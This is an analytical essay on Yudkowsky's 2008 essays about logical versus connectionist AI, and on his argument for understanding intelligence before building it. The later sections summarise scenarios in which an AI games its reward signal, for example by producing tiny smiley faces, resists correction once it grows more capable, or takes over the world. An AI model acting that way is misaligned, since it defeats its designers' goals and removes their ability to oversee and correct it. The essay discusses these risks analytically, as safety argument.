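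His contrasting example was Sebastian Thrun, a critic of Brooks who led the Stanford team that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars over 212 km of desert. The teams learned the course only two hours before the start, and each car had to carry all its computing power. Yudkowsky chose the race because it met the conditions Brooks's admirers cared about. It took place in the real world, sensors were imperfect, the cars had to react at once, and teams could write their programs however they liked. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Thrun said the key had been a common way of representing uncertainty, which let the car combine information from many sensors.

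This helps when, for example, a robot in a corridor is at one of two identical doors, A or B, and each is equally likely. A reflex that depends only on the current camera image has to do the same thing at both. However, the robot would have passed another door just before A and only blank wall just before B. If its camera reported a door a moment ago, and such reports are right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 for A. If a separate distance sensor favours A by 4 to 1, and its errors are unrelated to the camera's, the program multiplies the odds and gets 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. The robot needs a memory and a map to do this, and Brooks's approach avoided both.

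Thrun had also written a programming language called CES, short for "C++ for Embedded Systems". It adds probability distributions to C++ as a standard data type, so a programmer can combine uncertain readings as easily as adding numbers. A programmer can also leave part of the code blank and supply training examples, which the system uses to fill it in by methods such as gradient descent. Thrun used CES to program a robot that carries mail along corridors. He needed 137 lines of code and less than two hours of training, and he wrote that comparable systems usually take at least a hundred times as much code. A program for locating a robot shrank from 5,000 lines to 52.

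These figures are good evidence that the right building blocks save work. They are weaker evidence against subsumption, because Yudkowsky had no subsumption version of the mail robot to compare with. The language's designer also wrote the short program himself, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. One commenter asked whether Thrun's team had used CES for the desert race and, if not, why not.

### Apples, nonapples and inductive bias

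The essay's title comes from a story about a wagon that keeps catching fire. One of the builders announces that they must make it from "nonwood", and that they should also take nonapples to market, since people buy far more nonapples than apples. Unlike "wood", the word "nonwood" doesn't give a builder even a rough idea of what to fetch. Yudkowsky thought that much of the vocabulary of the new robotics had the same problem. "Asynchronous" means only that the processes don't run in step, which leaves open how to keep them from interfering with each other. "Parallel" covers any number of processors, and serial processing is the case where the number is one.

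He connected this to inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that allow a learner to go beyond the examples it has seen. Three yes-or-no inputs can be combined in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination. A learner that treats all 256 as equally likely can see seven of the eight cases and still not predict the last one better than chance, because the two remaining rules disagree about it. Another learner assumes that the answer copies one of the inputs, which leaves three rules. If it sees the input (1,0,0) with the answer 1, only "copy the first input" fits, so it needs no more examples.

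The learner can make mistakes when its assumption is false. If the true rule is parity (1 when the number of active inputs is odd), this learner will answer 1 for (1,1,0) when the right answer is 0. Averaged over all 256 rules, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Yudkowsky argues that learning is still possible because the real universe is much more orderly than a random one, so some assumptions help.

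In Yudkowsky's view, a central model and a central plan are restrictions that save the programmer work when they suit the task. When Brooks removed them, his programmers had to restore order by hand, one reflex at a time. Thrun replaced them with other restrictions. Yudkowsky concluded that many supposed architectures in AI are "just protests" rather than choices.

Brooks had proposed something more specific than this allows, reflex modules modelled on insects, as several commenters pointed out. Venu compared asynchronous messages to post that people collect when it suits them, and added that Brooks could hardly have built working robots from an architecture that didn't exist. Yudkowsky answered that almost any AI idea can be made to work on a few examples, and that the deadly words are "now we just have to scale it up". The warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to a single mail robot.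 Elsewhere in the comments, Yudkowsky was more generous, saying that Brooks had at least written real programs and that people who recommend "non-equilibrium economics" without saying which kind deserve much stronger criticism.

A commenter called Shane also challenged Yudkowsky's claim that subsumption is nearly impossible to program. He was apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Shane had once asked a roboticist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, about subsumption. The roboticist, who had run the German team that won the robot football world cup a few years earlier, told him that people liked it because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things. As far as the roboticist knew, all the top teams were using it at the time. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't match his own "meager investigations" and that he would treat his view as unstable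 until he had more evidence. Both men were reporting what others had told them, but Shane's source had experience building winning robots. Robot football also resembles the desert race in most of the ways Yudkowsky had listed, since the robots must act at once on imperfect information and teams can win with any method that works. Yudkowsky's claim was probably too strong, at least for robots that mainly need to react quickly.

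A commenter called Yvain defended nonapples, arguing that "not that" is useful advice when one bad idea is so attractive that everybody falls for it, even though the advice excludes very little. Someone who starts a mile's journey in a ditch may spend most of their effort climbing the first ten metres out of it. Yudkowsky called this a fair point. By this reasoning, the critics of symbolic AI could be right to tell people to stop writing databases of facts even if they were wrong about what to do next.

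### What logic is good for

Two days later, in *The Nature of Logic*, Yudkowsky discussed programs that print "Socrates is mortal". Some people had concluded from the failure of such programs that reason itself was inadequate and that AI needed emotions instead. He replied that the program had never done much of the reasoning. In his example, somebody uses it to save Socrates from a cup of hemlock. A person has to pick Socrates out from the surroundings, notice that he resembles other things that talk and wear clothes, decide that "human" is a category worth having, and type in that Socrates belongs to it. The program then supplies one implication. The person still has to work out what the word on the screen refers to, decide that Socrates ought to live, make a plan and knock the cup away.

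Yudkowsky credited the program with a small "quantum" of cognitive labour. He thought it too severe to say that the program contributes nothing because its premises already contain its conclusion. But the program only confirms that the step from human to mortal is valid, and logic doesn't determine when to ask whether Socrates is mortal.

According to Yudkowsky, logic is good at preserving truth, even through a million steps. He explained this by distinguishing statements from models, which are the collections of things that statements can be true or false of. If every green object in a box is round and every round object in it is soft, a program can conclude that the green ones are soft without looking in the box.

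Chip designers need this. A company about to manufacture a chip with a hundred million transistors wants to know that it multiplies correctly. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 340 trillion trillion trillion, which is too many to test. Engineers can instead describe the transistors in logical statements, such as "if this one is 0 now, that one will be 1 at the next tick", and use them to prove that the chip multiplies every pair correctly, provided that the real transistors behave as described.

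Transistors nearly always do. Each one is clearly distinct from its neighbours, and its state is clearly 0 or 1. Everyday categories have exceptions and blurred edges, and Yudkowsky pointed out what that does to a long derivation. Suppose that each step relies on a new premise that is true 999 times in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. The probability that every premise is true is then:

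| Number of steps | Probability that every premise is true |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99 |
| 693 | 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁵ |

If each step of a million-step derivation relied on a new premise, each premise could fail only about once in a hundred million times for the whole derivation to be 99% reliable. But the risk comes from the premises, not the number of steps. A million-step proof from the same ten premises would still be at least 99% reliable, because its conclusion must be true if those ten are. Common-sense reasoning is difficult because a program has to apply a rough rule such as "birds fly" to one new case after another, and each case may be an exception.

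Logic also has a related property called detachment, which means that once a program has proved a statement, it can use the statement and forget where it came from. This is convenient in mathematics, where a theorem stays proved, but it causes trouble in cases like the burglar alarm. Yudkowsky therefore regarded nonmonotonic logic as an attempt to make logic do something contrary to its nature. Since Bayesian networks handle such cases exactly, he concluded that logical AI had failed because its builders used the wrong mathematics and worked on an uninteresting part of the problem, not because they thought about AI mathematically.

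He conceded that one could write a logic that implements a Bayesian network, with statements about probabilities and arrows in place of statements about Socrates, but he saw no reason to bother. A commenter asked about the reverse, whether a logical database is just a Bayesian one in which every probability is 100%. For a fixed list of facts this is roughly right, and Jaynes had treated logic as that special case. But "all humans are mortal" also covers people who aren't in the database. A plain Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables and can't express that. The essay doesn't mention this advantage of logic, which is one of the main reasons people wanted to use logic for common sense.

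Yudkowsky also observed that logic doesn't determine which inference to make next. If a program could make ten different inferences at each point, and a proof takes twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search. Checking a finished proof takes only twenty steps. In 2008, engineers who wanted to prove a chip correct still had to suggest intermediate results for the program to work toward. He concluded that logic is better suited to verifying an argument than to finding one. He thought that choosing the next inference was still a mathematical problem, but one that required mathematics other than logic.

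### Neural networks without the marketing

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, published on 17 November, Yudkowsky wrote that people who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems, in the tone of "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" He called this successful marketing. When readers revisited the essays four years later, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* summarized his answer as saying that the two are "just two different designs out of many possible ones".

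Yudkowsky retold the history from the perceptron to backpropagation as a problem in calculus to show how ordinary neural networks are. He pointed out that extra layers don't help if their units are purely linear. If one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, a single layer that multiplies by six does the same. In his account, a neural network's behaviour changes smoothly as its continuous settings change, so a program can improve it by following the slope.

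Backpropagation seemed so obvious to Yudkowsky in hindsight that, if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed it was invented within a couple of hours of the perceptron, or three days at most. It took seventeen years, from 1957 to 1974, though he conceded that gradient descent may not have been familiar to the people involved. He used the delay to attack anyone who said that AI was thirty years away, so work on Friendly AI could wait. He argued that if a simple piece of calculus can take seventeen years, a theory of how to make powerful AI safe could easily take thirty. The comparison is a reason to start early, but one case is weak evidence of how long any other discovery will take.

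Yudkowsky wrote that the promoters of neural networks had left out the mathematics and presented the networks as a revolt against Spock, the coldly logical character in *Star Trek*, and as the side of freedom, flexibility and decentralisation in a war against rigid authority. He thought this was backwards, since backpropagation uses much deeper mathematics than the syllogism about Socrates does. He compared backpropagation to Newton and the syllogism to Aristotle. He also called a neural network "more analyzable" than a logic program, because more of the work happens on a chip where he could look at it, and less in the head of the person typing in facts. That is a fair description of where the work happens, but it leaves out the opacity of the weights, which Minsky had considered the networks' most serious fault.

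Marketing also explains the two camps only in part. The split went back to the early 1960s, and funding had reinforced it. One commenter argued that AI had earned a bad name by promising too much, so people seeking money for new work had to distance themselves from the old, which produced labels like GOFAI. That would explain why the labels lasted even if nobody had lied.

A commenter using the name Marvin Minsky, who may or may not have been Minsky himself, objected that Yudkowsky had evidently not read *Perceptrons*. The commenter said that even a network with many layers can't determine whether a picture shows one connected object or several, unless it has roughly as many layers as the picture has points, but admitted having no decent proof of this. He also complained that physicists can win a Nobel Prize for showing that a popular theory fails, while connectionists whose network can't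 recognise something keep quiet and look for a different customer.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never said backpropagation invalidated *Perceptrons*. He wrote that perceptrons can't learn XOR and that the proof needn't be extended to several layers, because a stack of linear layers is still linear. This argument doesn't apply to the book's units, which have thresholds and so are not linear. A hidden layer of them can compute XOR. The book's results about connectedness are also much harder to get around than the one about XOR. Yudkowsky added that he was "no fan of neurons", a remark readers were still arguing about many years later.

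The commenter was right that the problem is hard for neural networks, but he was wrong about the number of layers. A network can first mark which neighbouring points belong together. It can then mark every pair of points joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and so on. Each doubling takes one layer of AND units and one of OR units, so a picture with a thousand points needs ten doublings and a little over twenty layers. However, each doubling would also need about a billion AND units, and a network that could do the task in principle might never learn it from examples.

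### Why one camp's failures don't support the other

Yudkowsky's name for the argument he was attacking was the Lemon Glazing Fallacy. It goes like this:

- All earlier attempts at AI have failed to produce real intelligence.
- None of those attempts used delicious lemon glazing.
- Therefore an AI with delicious lemon glazing will work.

Nobody would accept this, yet he thought people did accept the same argument when it was about neural networks instead of glazing. The argument seems plausible only if there are two possibilities. If exactly one approach will work and there are two equally likely candidates, ruling out one makes the other certain, but with a thousand equally likely candidates, ruling out one raises each of the others only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. Anyone who presents logic and neural networks as the only options can therefore count every failed logic program as evidence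 for neural networks.

A system's failure doesn't show which part is at fault either. A computer stops working when someone pulls out the power cord, but that is no reason to build computers without processors. The failed AI programs all ran on silicon, and nobody concluded that transistors should be made of carbon. Yudkowsky applied the same rule to neural networks, which had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. He didn't think this fact alone supported any conclusion.

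He went further than his own principles allow, however. He believed that GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon, and he said that this came from his understanding of intelligence. The failure of a thousand programs in Prolog, a language for logic programming, was in his view not even suggestive evidence for it. Bayes' theorem gives a different answer. Say that logical AI is as likely as not to be workable, and that if it is workable each serious attempt has one chance in a thousand of success. A thousand failures in a row then have a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if the approach is workable, and 1 if it isn't. The probability that it is workable falls from 50% to

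0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%.

The evidence would be much weaker if the computers of the time were too slow for any approach to succeed, because then even a sound approach would be expected to fail. The same is true of neural networks, whose thirty years of failure Yudkowsky also set aside. But failures are still some evidence against an approach unless success was impossible from the start. The mistake in the lemon-glazing argument is to assign all the probability that the failed approach loses to a single rival.

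### Systems that fit neither camp

Yudkowsky's direct evidence that the choice was false was a short list of systems that belong to neither camp. The first was Bayesian networks, which are parallel, decentralised and able to reason from incomplete evidence, all qualities that people praised in neural networks. Yet a mathematician can prove from the axioms of probability that their answers are correct, which sounds more like logic. When a network's graph contains loops, programs often approximate the answer by random sampling. The approximation provably approaches the right answer if the sampling runs for long enough, but he admitted that in practice people stop too early.

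Yudkowsky denied that Bayesian networks combine the advantages of logic and neural networks. He called them "simply a different point in the space of algorithms, with different properties", and did not present them as the recipe for AI. A commenter joked that Bayesian networks might be the new lemon glazing, except that they had been around for 23 years. The joke was unfair, because Yudkowsky had argued that they provably solve a particular kind of problem, not that they would succeed because logic had failed.

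Another of his examples was a robot he had seen in a video at a neuroscience seminar. It started out walking and learned to run in about a minute, with some support to keep it steady. A network of about twenty neurons controlled the robot, and its builders had copied that network from detailed studies of biology. Each neuron had its own name and equation, and the builders knew how the whole network worked. It had little in common with the large uniform networks that people train by backpropagation, and it didn't fit the idea that neural networks are for people who prefer not to specify how things work.

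Google's translation program provided the last example. At a conference the day before, someone had told Yudkowsky that the program was a triumph for the side of chaos, because it translated Arabic although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He answered that this was no more remarkable than Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, having programmers who were poor at chess. As far as he knew, the translator used well-understood Bayesian methods. The usual method at the time picks the English sentence that maximises

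P(English sentence) × P(Arabic sentence | English sentence).

This is Bayes' theorem without the denominator, which is the same for every candidate. The program estimates the first factor from a large collection of English text, so that factor measures how natural the sentence is. It estimates the second from documents that exist in both languages. No one on the team has to know Arabic, because human translators have already put their knowledge into those documents.

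Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was at the same conference, so Yudkowsky asked him. Norvig said the team had started with a real Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky replied that it probably hadn't been a real Bayesian calculation anyway, since such programs assume things are independent when they aren't. Norvig answered with the punchline of an old joke, saying they had already established what kind of algorithm it was and were now haggling over the price.

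Small departures from the formula can change the result. In statistical translation, designers often raised one of the factors to a power that they had picked by testing. Imagine two candidate sentences, one fluent and one literal:

| | P(English) | P(Arabic given English) | Product | Product with the second factor squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.00008 | 0.0000016 |
| Literal | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

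Bayes' theorem picks the fluent sentence, and the adjusted formula picks the literal one. If the adjusted formula translates better, that seems to count against the Bayesian-standard claim. Yudkowsky's remark about independence provides an answer, because when the estimated probabilities are wrong, an adjustment may bring the product closer to what a correct calculation would give. Showing that it does would require the correct probabilities, which nobody has for Arabic sentences. The translator was neither a database of grammatical rules nor a neural network, so the exchange with Norvig supports the dichotomy claim well. It does little to support or undermine the Bayesian-standard claim.

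### A real divide, or a large space with one fence?

The best objection in the comments came from someone who remembered the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. He agreed with Yudkowsky about the history and the technical details, but said many people had used "neural networks" as shorthand for continuous computation, as opposed to the discrete steps of logic. He had read *Parallel Distributed Processing* as one example of how to do things differently, not as the only way. The logicians had also explored many kinds of logic by the 1970s. He therefore saw the dichotomy as a boundary between two regions of possible designs. The boundary was also cultural. AI researchers at the time didn't learn continuous mathematics and didn't want to see it in their papers, and he thought this probably helped explain the seventeen years before backpropagation.

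The commenter's division describes the field better than the one Yudkowsky attacked, and it accounts for his counterexamples. Bayesian networks, the running robot and Google's translator all compute with continuous quantities, which puts them on the same side of the boundary as neural networks. These examples are consistent with a real boundary, but they show that "continuous" covers so many designs that recommending it gives little guidance about what to build. The commenter and Yudkowsky can both be right, as long as nobody treats the failure of logic as support for one particular continuous design.

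Ashok Goel argued in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) that the real division is between empiricists and rationalists, who have long disagreed in philosophy about whether knowledge comes mainly from experience or from reason. He wrote that the symbolic and connectionist camps attack caricatures of each other. Symbolic researchers criticise backpropagation, but connectionists are committed to learning associations from data, by whatever algorithm. Connectionists criticise the rule-based programs of the 1980s, but symbolic researchers are committed to knowledge, however it is stored.

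This counts against Yudkowsky's reduction of each camp to one algorithm. A connectionist can accept that a neural network is only a smooth function trained by gradient descent and still believe that learning from data is the basis of intelligence. But Goel's version doesn't divide the field cleanly either. A Bayesian network can get its structure from an expert and its probabilities from data, and Thrun's mail robot ran on hand-written code with gaps that training filled in. Both systems use knowledge and experience, so their designers didn't have to choose between the two.

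The mail robot also makes it harder to accept what Yudkowsky wrote about hybrids. He pitied the "poor souls" who try to escape the two camps and, after great effort, propose a system with both logical and neural components. Compromise isn't always the best policy, he wrote, even if it sounds wise. This is a fair criticism of people who combine the two methods only because they are the famous ones, since their choice is based on marketing. But it isn't an argument against hybrids themselves, which should be considered on the same terms as any other algorithm.

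Yudkowsky had described a good reason for such a combination two days earlier. A logical system can check a proof of a million steps, but logic doesn't determine which step to try next, so engineers had to suggest the steps. A system that learned from experience to make good suggestions could do this instead, with logic still checking each step. Yudkowsky didn't draw this conclusion, but researchers later built successful systems that divided the work this way.

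## Late 2008: the case for understanding intelligence before building it

People who agreed that the failures of logic didn't favour neural networks could still bet on them because the brain is a network of neurons and is intelligent. On 18 November, the day after *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky answered this argument in *Failure By Analogy* (2008). Over the next three weeks he extended his criticism to every plan for building an AI that its builders wouldn't understand.

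### What a likeness to the brain is worth

Yudkowsky wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. The network and the brain both consist of many connected units, but real neurons send brief pulses rather than smoothly varying numbers. In 2008 nobody had found neurons passing errors backwards through their connections, as backpropagation requires.

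He also doubted that neurons were the part worth copying. Evolution can't make several coordinated changes at once, so it often keeps a poor material even when a better one exists. The forces that hold proteins together are much weaker than those that hold silicon together, and nobody thinks animals owe their abilities to that weakness. Similarly, brains may work well because natural selection has refined their design for so long, and neurons may simply be the material it had.

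Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Wright brothers' work. They looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that birds didn't appear in their final calculations. A wing produces lift by pushing air downwards, and an aeroplane would fly just as well if no bird had ever existed. The inventors who built machines with flapping wings could rely only on the resemblance to birds.

Yudkowsky judged an argument by how shocked a person could reasonably be if its prediction turned out to be wrong. Astronomers who use general relativity to predict where Mercury will be next July could reasonably be shocked to find it in the orbit of Mars. Someone who expects house prices to rise because they haven't fallen for twenty years has no good reason to be shocked if they fall. Yudkowsky thought that predictions based on a likeness to the brain were as weak as the one about house prices.

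Yudkowsky applied the test to people who estimate that a brain handles 10¹⁷ signals a second and propose to buy a computer that does as many operations. One can reach that figure by assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, with up to a thousand signals a second at each. He asked why that much computing should produce intelligence, and wanted an answer that didn't mention the brain, just as the Wright brothers could have explained how wings work to someone who had never seen a bird.

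One commenter, apparently Hanson, asked whether Yudkowsky was just telling people to prefer better analogies. Yudkowsky did accept some analogies in the essay. If a log served as a bridge over one river, another log will probably work over the next, and mathematicians can use an analogy to guess a theorem and then prove it. But he thought a single difference between two complicated things could make an analogy between them fail, since changing one bit of a program's input can change its output completely. This is true of programs in general, but he had written in 2002 that a small disturbance makes a neural network perform only slightly worse.

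The test is also too strict. The brain shows that a very large number of slow, simple units can produce intelligence, and there was no comparable example for databases of typed-in facts. This doesn't guarantee that artificial networks will work, but by Bayes' theorem it can still raise the probability that they will. Yudkowsky was right that their likeness to the brain couldn't justify confidence, but it was enough to justify an experiment, and he conceded elsewhere that even flapping wings had been worth trying once.

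### Democracy, capitalism and lemon glazing

In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), published the same day, Yudkowsky described people who argue from how attractive an idea sounds. They expect good things from neural networks because, they say, the networks are decentralised like democracies or emergent like capitalism. He listed fourteen contrasts they draw between a "Dark Side" and a "Light Side", including top-down versus bottom-up, serial versus parallel and rigid versus flexible. Bayesian networks, which he had discussed the day before, have features from both sides.

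Yudkowsky concluded from the field's broken promises that people should say 60% if their information is only good enough to be right six times in ten. But a few paragraphs later he wrote that an AI design will fail if its builder only hopes, rather than knows, that it will work. Taken literally, these conflict, because a well-calibrated builder who says 60% should succeed six times in ten. He noted that "various obvious caveats" applied, and gave the example of a search, which nobody can be sure will succeed before running it. He phrased the claim about AI designs as a prediction, but it makes more sense as a warning against wishful thinking than as a law about all AI projects.

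### Five ways to build an AI without understanding it

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, published on 7 December 2008, opens with a conversation in which a man asks Yudkowsky whether he uses neural networks. Yudkowsky replies, "I think emphatically not." The man says that they are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky answers that not knowing how a network solves a problem can't be what makes it work better. The man then suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron, and is aghast to learn that Yudkowsky wants to understand intelligence.

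The essay lists five proposals that Yudkowsky said people might have heard:

1. Calculate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the most advanced neural-network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it.
3. Type a huge number of common-sense facts into a computer, so that intelligence emerges from them.
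4. Scan the brain in detail and build a duplicate part by part.
5. Obtain an enormous amount of computing power and evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved the brain.

Yudkowsky thought all five were ways for people to convince themselves they could build an AI without knowing how intelligence works. He added that this belief is "not necessarily false". He expected brain duplication and evolution to succeed eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets. He didn't say whether the supercomputer running neural networks would succeed.

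There is a reason to treat matching the brain's computing speed differently from copying a brain or rerunning evolution. A sufficiently exact copy would include whatever makes the brain intelligent, and a sufficiently long rerun could find it again. A computer that only matches the brain's speed has only one of the brain's properties. Its success depends on whether the available algorithms can find the rest, and the essay doesn't discuss what they could find with much more computing power and data.

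A commenter on *Failure By Analogy* proposed simulating a whole brain, and expected the necessary scanning and computing power within 15 to 20 years. The person who replied, apparently Yudkowsky, made the same distinction between copying and understanding. He agreed that the project would eventually succeed if people were willing to set ethics aside and run flawed copies in order to correct them. But he doubted that anyone had yet reproduced a useful biological function by studying individual neurons without also understanding the circuit as a whole.

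### No ground for hope

Yudkowsky's case for understanding first combines two arguments, and the first is about whether a project will work. He argued that without insight, people lack the knowledge that would justify their hopes. Medieval alchemists memorised many things one could do with acid, but they couldn't explain why a particular recipe should produce gold. He thought the builders of logical AI had been in the same position. The connectionists couldn't make this criticism, because they couldn't explain step by step how their own networks would produce intelligence. They complained instead that logical AI wasn't parallel or fuzzy enough.

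Yudkowsky compared such plans to hitting the problem with a very big rock. One man he knew insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and arrive as soon as somebody was willing to spend that much. Yudkowsky objected that people who don't understand intelligence tend to conclude that it can't be understood, when they know only that they don't understand it.

This argument shows that a builder may have no right to expect success, not that the builder will fail. Experience can also give reason for hope where theory doesn't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism, and they had good reason to expect it to relieve pain because it had done so many times. Similarly, researchers who repeatedly find that larger versions of a system perform better have some reason to build an even larger one. The house-price example is a fair warning that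 trends can end, but a measured trend is much better evidence than a resemblance to the brain.

### No ground for expecting a good outcome

His second argument applies even if the project works. Yudkowsky told the man in the conversation that even if he could build an AI without understanding it, he couldn't predict that anything good would come of it. Yudkowsky had made this case at length in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

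The chapter starts from the computer science result that no general method can determine whether any given program multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they only have to choose one design they understand. A civil engineer likewise doesn't need to predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold 30 tonnes, only to design a bridge that will. A builder who accepts any program that seems to work gives up this advantage.

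Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of forest with tanks and 50 without. They had kept another 100 photos for testing, and the network classified all of them correctly. But in the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

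| Photo | Correct answer | Answer of a network that detects clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | Tank | Tank |
| No tank, sunny | No tank | No tank |
| Tank, sunny | Tank | No tank |
| No tank, cloudy | No tank | Tank |

The researchers' photos were all of the kinds in the first two rows, where detecting clouds gives the right answer. Their test was a good one for such photos, because a network that got 3% of them wrong would have had only a 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right. But no number of similar photos would have revealed that the network was detecting clouds.

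He thought the same thing could happen with an AI's goals. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that this recognition serve as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. A weak AI might be able to get smiles only by doing what people want, but if it became far more powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces instead. Hibbard replied that the tank example doesn't apply to reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in general, and that in his design people's expressions of agreement would also train the AI's recognition of happiness.

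Feedback of this kind could correct many mistakes during development. But Yudkowsky was concerned about what happens once the AI can resist correction, and Hibbard's reply, as the chapter summarises it, doesn't address that. This is why the safety argument is stronger than the argument about hope. Past results are a good guide to aspirin because the next patient usually resembles earlier ones, but an AI that becomes more capable than its testers will have options it never had during testing. The argument shows only that passing the tests is weak evidence that such an AI would be safe, not that it would be harmful.

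### The nightmare scenario

In the chapter, Yudkowsky didn't regard understanding as strictly necessary for building an AI. He suggested that the minimum level of understanding needed falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, with a vast amount of trial and error and no understanding. Faster computers therefore make it easier to combine poorly understood techniques into a working AI, but he saw no obvious reason why they would help make it Friendly. He thought one path to global catastrophe was for researchers to build an AI this way while mistakenly believing it would be friendly.

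Neural networks worried him in particular because they are opaque, meaning that users can't tell how a network reaches its decisions. He thought this would be hard to change, and that the inventors of neural networks hadn't been thinking about Friendly AI. In his "nightmare scenario", the field would end up with powerful, mature and publicly available techniques that produce non-Friendly AI, and building a Friendly one would mean redoing three decades of work from scratch.

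This is hard to reconcile with his November remark that neural networks are "more analyzable" than logic programs, and he later wrote about their opacity again. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), quotes a passage he wrote with Bostrom. They warned that it may be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a particular judgement, and regarded decision trees and Bayesian networks as much more transparent.

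In the chapter, Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might improve itself more safely by inventing changes to its own code and then proving that they preserve its goals, much as engineers prove that a chip multiplies correctly. This comes close to the division of labour between learning and logic that he didn't consider when he dismissed hybrids in November. The builders would still have to state the right goals precisely enough for a proof.

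### What Hanson, Harris and other readers replied

Robin Hanson replied on 7 December that some systems are just a mass of details, and that people can master them only by mastering those details. He asked how often great insights occur and how many AI would need, and found the record so far unencouraging. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their wider exchange about how fast AI would advance. In it, Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many smaller features that developers can add or share. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, but Hanson didn't think even that would be nearly enough for one project to take over the world. He saw little sign of such a series of insights in AI research. He wrote that researchers kept rearranging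 a few old architectures and that their systems were "starved for content".

Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a different question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. The distinction is fair, but a builder who plans to wait for understanding needs the answer to both to be yes. The next day he wrote that he had exhausted himself trying to work out why he believed what he did about the balance between large insights and "unavoidable nitty-gritty". He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, yet four chimpanzees don't equal one human. Small brains therefore can't just be added up, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better design and how much from having a single larger brain.

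They also disagreed about what the first working AI would need to contain. Yudkowsky said its programmers couldn't leave out Bayes' rule, causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what) or modus ponens (the rule for concluding B from A and "if A then B"). Hanson replied that babies clearly do without Bayes' rule and modus ponens, and that an AI would need to inherit large amounts of human knowledge. Yudkowsky explained that he meant a system that revises its beliefs in response to evidence, not one with the formula written inside it. Hanson conceded that babies follow some implications of Bayes' rule but said they clearly miss many others.

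Another commenter, apparently Will Pearson, expected AI to require a little insight and a lot of adjusting parameters without knowing why the resulting values work. In his essay, Yudkowsky doesn't argue against this possibility, beyond saying that work without insight is difficult and tedious.

Jed Harris thought Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated version of the field. He wrote that "neural networks" had stood for statistical learning in general for a while, until serious researchers began to study statistical learning directly. He asked what Yudkowsky thought of the best current work, and named Thrun, the roboticist Andrew Ng and the linguist Christopher Manning, all at Stanford.

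Yudkowsky agreed that much of AI had moved far ahead. He approved of statistical learning because its researchers could often say, at least in the abstract, what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. He objected to start-ups and projects that aimed at general intelligence, many of which still trusted mysterious algorithms. This narrows his criticism considerably and sets a lower standard for understanding, since knowing which regularities a method exploits is much less than having a theory of intelligence.

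### Predictions, advice and open questions

Readers later disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted in these writings. Some of his statements are definite enough to compare with later events:

- He wrote in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't."
- He wrote in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that duplicating the brain and evolving an AI "will eventually work" with enough time and resources.
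- He told Hanson that the first system would need modus ponens, causal graphs and Bayes' rule, which its programmers "can't exactly leave out".
- His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book states, "The better the computing hardware, the less understanding you need to build an AI."
- He also wrote there that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered non-opaque".

Others are advice, which could be good or bad whatever happened later:

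- In *Failure By Analogy*, he told readers to be "especially suspicious" of anyone who expects a machine to do something because it resembles something else that does it.
- In *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he told builders not to expect good things from an AI without "a good idea of how specifically it is going to happen". For Friendliness, they should ask whether they are "forced to believe" in it.
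- He ended his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book by urging people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

He left three important questions open:

- He called the belief that one can build AI without understanding intelligence "not necessarily false" in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, and didn't say whether a brain-scale computer running neural networks would succeed.
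- He was still asking himself on 8 December "how much of the AI problem compresses to large insights", as he told Hanson.
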